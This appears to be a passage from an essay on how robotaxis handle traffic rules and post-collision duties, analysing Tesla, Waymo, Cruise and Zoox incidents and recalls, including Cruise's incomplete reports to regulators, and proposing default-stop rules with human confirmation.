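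These conditions are stricter than many human drivers' habits, but the breach saved only a few seconds and prevented no harm. The Drive pointed out that most American states require a full stop. The car also relied on its sensors to check the conditions, so if it missed a cyclist, it would roll through the junction. A full stop would have given the car and its driver a second chance to notice her.

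Tesla released the function in October 2020. It met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function, then decided to disable it through a recall of 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. The rule was written down and could have been reviewed from the start, yet the report's chronology lists no discussion with the regulator for almost 15 months after the release.

In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported a much larger recall, of nearly 363,000 Teslas. The problems included incomplete stops and driving straight on from turn-only lanes. Driving straight on from a turn-only lane looks like an error, since no designer would have a reason to want it.

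### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's violations are harder to classify. American drivers must generally stop and stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo robotaxi stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children getting off.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation for a group of these violations. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' intentions. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it, or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way.

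Waymo intended its cars to make way for buses, but not to pass a stopped school bus. The breach happened because a wrong prediction triggered the rule about making way, which then overrode the more important duty to stay stopped. The remedy was to stop the car from prioritizing making way over staying stopped. This supports the case against planned breaches in one respect, because any rule that lets a car override another rule can also be triggered by mistake.

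The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo finished updating them on 17 November 2025. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. After documenting 19 violations, the school district in Austin, Texas, had asked Waymo to stop driving at school times. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had done so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to the district, Waymo refused its request. By late January the district had counted 23 violations, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

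One violation after the update had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, gives preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The assistant was mistaken, and nobody had decided to break the rule. Relying on remote approval, as Germany does, carries a similar risk, because a supervisor who misreads the scene can approve the wrong manoeuvre.

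Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that the company's cars perform better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year in Austin. On 12 January, five other vehicles also passed the bus. But human drivers meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars do, so the comparison should use violations per encounter.

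On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall had worked, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified in its earlier investigation happened after the software update was complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The query is not a finding of fault, but if NHTSA's count is right, either the update did not fully work or something else caused the cars to pass buses.

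### Evidence that would move each side

A trial could compare cars that are allowed to make one specified deviation from the traffic rules, such as mounting a kerb at walking pace to let an ambulance pass, with cars that must wait for remote approval. Researchers would count collisions and near misses per thousand opportunities to deviate and measure how long the ambulance waited. They should include cars that stayed put, since these can also cause crashes.

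If the cars that deviated saved ambulances a minute each and caused no more collisions than the other cars, opponents could object only on grounds of trust and the authority of the law. If remote staff usually answered within a few seconds, there would be little reason to let the car decide alone. The researchers should also check recordings to see how often the conditions for deviating were actually met. If a car mounted the kerb because it mistook a delivery van for an ambulance, that error would count against the policy even if nobody was hurt.

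Swerving to avoid a child is too rare and too dangerous to test in a road trial. Researchers could instead reconstruct real collisions and compare hard braking alone with braking and swerving, including unseen pedestrians on the pavement as often as they are there in real life.

Police records, including California's notices of noncompliance, could supply some of the figures. But an officer who sees a car roll through a stop sign cannot tell whether its maker planned this or its software missed the sign. Companies would have to report which it was, and regulators would need the car's records to check.

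## Can a vehicle tell which duty applies after a collision?

If a car's software misreads a collision, the car may carry out the wrong duty afterwards. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco and stopped. Its software then made it pull over, which dragged her along the road.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how the company had dealt with regulators. Koopman (2024) combined their reports into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He notes that parts of Exponent's report are heavily redacted, and advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

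### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the kerb lane, with a human-driven Nissan beside it. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise car accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, because its software predicted she would be gone before it arrived.

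The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h), and its driver fled. About two seconds later she entered the Cruise car's lane, some 21 feet ahead of it. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided her completely, but the car sent its braking command about half a second later. The rest took less than nine seconds:

| Seconds after contact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the software records a side impact |
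| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software responds to the wheel slip by starting a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

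Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains how the software chose what to do after a collision. The choice depended on who else was involved, which part of the car took the impact and how severe the impact seemed. Simplified to this crash, there were two rules:

frontal impact with a pedestrian → stay stopped

side impact with a pedestrian → pull over

Cruise's designers had already programmed the car with the right secondary duty, but the car didn't perform it because its software classified a frontal impact as a side impact.

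Exponent also found that the car's software had located both the woman and the car incorrectly (Carrier Management, 2024). The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map data error kept the software from recognising this, so the car tried to pull over unnecessarily. Cruise calls the map error a contributing factor rather than a leading cause.

The software last classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before contact. It still braked, because something occupied the space ahead and might be a person, but it did not make the same assumption when the car moved again. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The wheel slip stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

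Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It said that with its updated collision detection, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The recall report doesn't explain how the new software distinguishes the two kinds of impact. Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

That estimate depends on how narrowly Cruise defined the problem. The recall report describes a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. Koopman notes that remote staff first saw her on the bonnet. If she was there, the software may also have misclassified collisions with people who were not already lying in the road.

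NHTSA closed the federal investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating (*ODI Resume*, 2025). Cruise had identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, and five of those conflicts ended in a collision. The summary doesn't record how often the car chose the right response after those five collisions.

### Koopman's objection to the minimal risk condition

Cruise designed the pull-over to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Koopman objects that the term implies the lowest possible risk, while the engineering standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so other stops might be safer. The Cruise car was already stationary 1.78 seconds after contact, and it then injured the woman further while driving to what its software treated as a better place to stop. Koopman argues that before the car moves at all, its software should locate every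 vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car.

There are good reasons to pull over, since a car left in a traffic lane can cause a second collision or hold up an ambulance. San Francisco officials had complained about robotaxis blocking streets, and Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced Cruise's design. He agrees that a car should normally clear the lane quickly, but thinks that collision scenes vary so much that it should first wait briefly for remote staff. The timing of this crash supports him, since the staff connected within five seconds of contact, but the car had set off in less than two. In its school-bus recall, Waymo later had to correct a similar tendency in its cars to get out of the way.

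### Cruise's failure to report

Cruise also had duties to get help and to report. Its remote staff, contractors in Arizona, saw and heard the collision within seconds. A bystander alerted the emergency services within about two minutes, but Koopman found no sign that the remote staff or anyone else at Cruise called them.

The company at first misclassified the event, as the car's software had. Twenty minutes after the crash, its incident team labelled it a minor collision, and the team took two hours to change the label to a major collision with injury. The team did not have clear confirmation of the dragging until 3:45 the next morning, when it looked up data that the remote staff already had.

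Misclassification doesn't explain how Cruise then disclosed the dragging, however. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. The company relied on a video to disclose it and did not mention it aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the crash report form required a description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's reports of 3 and 11 October both left out everything the car did after its first stop. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on 3 October but did not describe the dragging in a crash report until 3 November.

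The penalties came from several authorities:

- California's vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023.
- The California Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024).
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 and at least two years of extra reporting, including on software updates and known traffic violations.
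- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, under an agreement that lets them revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms within three years.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and argued that Cruise misled the public, at some point intentionally, by deciding not to correct its first press statement. Ten months after Quinn Emanuel's report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

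People can therefore fail to meet an explicit duty even when it clearly applies. Better sensors would have helped the woman under the car, but they would not have changed the reports, because the people who approved the wording already had the facts. Only someone with independent access to the car's records could have quickly caught what the reports left out.

### Two Waymo collisions

In November 2025 a Waymo robotaxi in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on a passenger's foot. The only detailed account is Waymo's own crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), and it isn't an official finding. Just after midnight, two passengers took off their seat belts and opened the right rear door while the car was moving. The car detected the open door and slowed down in its lane. One passenger stepped out, and the right rear tyre came to rest on their right foot. The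 car did not move again until the emergency services lifted its right side. The passenger went to hospital with moderate injuries.

Staying put kept the car's weight on the foot for longer, but it was not necessarily the wrong choice, because rolling forward a few centimetres might have freed the foot or injured it more. Waymo's report does not record how long the car waited, whether the software detected the foot, or whether remote staff considered moving the car. It is therefore unclear whether the car stayed because someone judged this safest or because it had no other response.

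The aftermath was better in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl fell, got up and walked to the kerb, while the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Waymo says the car stayed until the police cleared it to leave, as Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*.

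The car pulled over, as Cruise's had, but only after a person had become involved. It was also a much easier case, because the girl had walked away from the car in daylight. The collision doesn't show what the system would have done if she had been under the car.

Neither federal inquiry appears to have published a conclusion. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists Waymo's "post-impact response" among the matters the agency will investigate. The NTSB was still investigating every aspect of the crash when it released its preliminary account on 3 March 2026. A Reuters report of 9 November, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions NHTSA's inquiry but gives no outcome.

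### Moving aside and staying put

Pulling over injured the woman in San Francisco, and staying put prolonged the pressure on the passenger's foot in Scottsdale. Either response can be right after some collisions and harmful after others. The label "side impact" covers both a scraped door and a collision with a person whom the software has wrongly placed beside the car. The rule "somebody is hurt, so don't move" applies both when a person is lying in front of the car and when a person is pinned by one of its tyres.

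Three collisions can't show how often this happens. They attracted attention because somebody was hurt, and nobody has published a count of the collisions after which a robotaxi moved aside or stayed put without causing further harm. Cruise and Waymo also used different software, so the better outcome in Santa Monica may be due to the company, the circumstances or luck.

The cases also don't show that explicit duties work worse than a ranking of outcomes. A planner that ranks outcomes, if it had wrongly detected the woman beside the car, would have predicted no harm from pulling over and could have made the same choice.

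### Finer triggers and a default stop

One remedy is to divide collisions into more kinds, each with its own duty. In Scottsdale, a category for a person pinned by a tyre could have prompted the car to ask for instructions. But each new category is another distinction the software can get wrong, and it must make these distinctions just after an impact, when its information is poorest. In San Francisco, the woman was so close to the car that its bodywork hid much of her from its lidar (laser sensors that measure distance).

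A default stop needs less information. In the notation of defeasible logic, a designer could write:

c1: collision ⇒ O(stay stopped)

c2: collision, everyone located, path clear, human confirms ⇒ P(move aside)

c2 > c1

The car may then move only if the software can establish all the conditions in c2. In San Francisco the software could not have located the woman, so the car would have stayed put. In Santa Monica the conditions held once the girl reached the kerb and the agent checked the scene. In Scottsdale the car would still have stayed on the person's foot, so the designer needs another rule that lets rescuers direct the car to move slightly. The default also needs exceptions for places where staying put is more dangerous, such as a level crossing with a train approaching.

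The delay adds a risk, which a designer can estimate. Suppose a car that waits 30 seconds in its lane has a one in 10,000 chance of being hit from behind, and that dragging someone is ten times as bad as such a collision. Waiting is then better if the chance that somebody is under the car is above one in 100,000. The chance is far higher than that when the car has just lost track of a pedestrian directly in front of it, but it might be lower after a scrape with a parked van on an empty motorway.

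### Checks under the car

Robotaxis that have been standing still can also fail to detect a person or animal beside or under them. An automated summary in OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025) describes a Waymo car that drove off and killed a cat underneath it. In May 2025 a rider on an electric scooter hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. At speeds below 0.5 metres per second, its software could lose track of a person lying right next to it. Zoox updated the software in 270 vehicles.

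A camera or other sensor under the car would help, but designers can also make better use of the information they already have. If the software was tracking a person a few metres away before the impact and can't find her afterwards, it should assume she is under the car until it finds her somewhere else. In the Cruise crash, this rule would have kept the car still without any new sensor.

Signs of resistance, such as a spinning wheel, are a useful backup but come too late to prevent harm. The Cruise car's wheel spun two seconds after the car set off, and the car took another five seconds to stop. Braking hard at the first sign would have shortened the dragging.

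Engineers could test this on a closed track by simulating an impact, placing a dummy at different positions around and under the stopped car, and counting how often the car tries to move.

### Human confirmation

Remote staff can't confirm that it is safe to move unless the car waits for them. Zoox has a separate system that detects impacts and alerts its remote staff, but an alert doesn't by itself hold the car in place. The recall report doesn't record whether the system sent an alert in May 2025, when the car started to move after the collision.

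A remote assistant may also get the answer wrong, as when one told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. After a collision, the assistant should see video from before the impact as well as the current view, because a person who was hit may no longer be visible to the cameras. An assistant who can't tell whether anyone is under the car should be able to answer "don't know", and the car should then stay stopped until somebody at the scene has looked.
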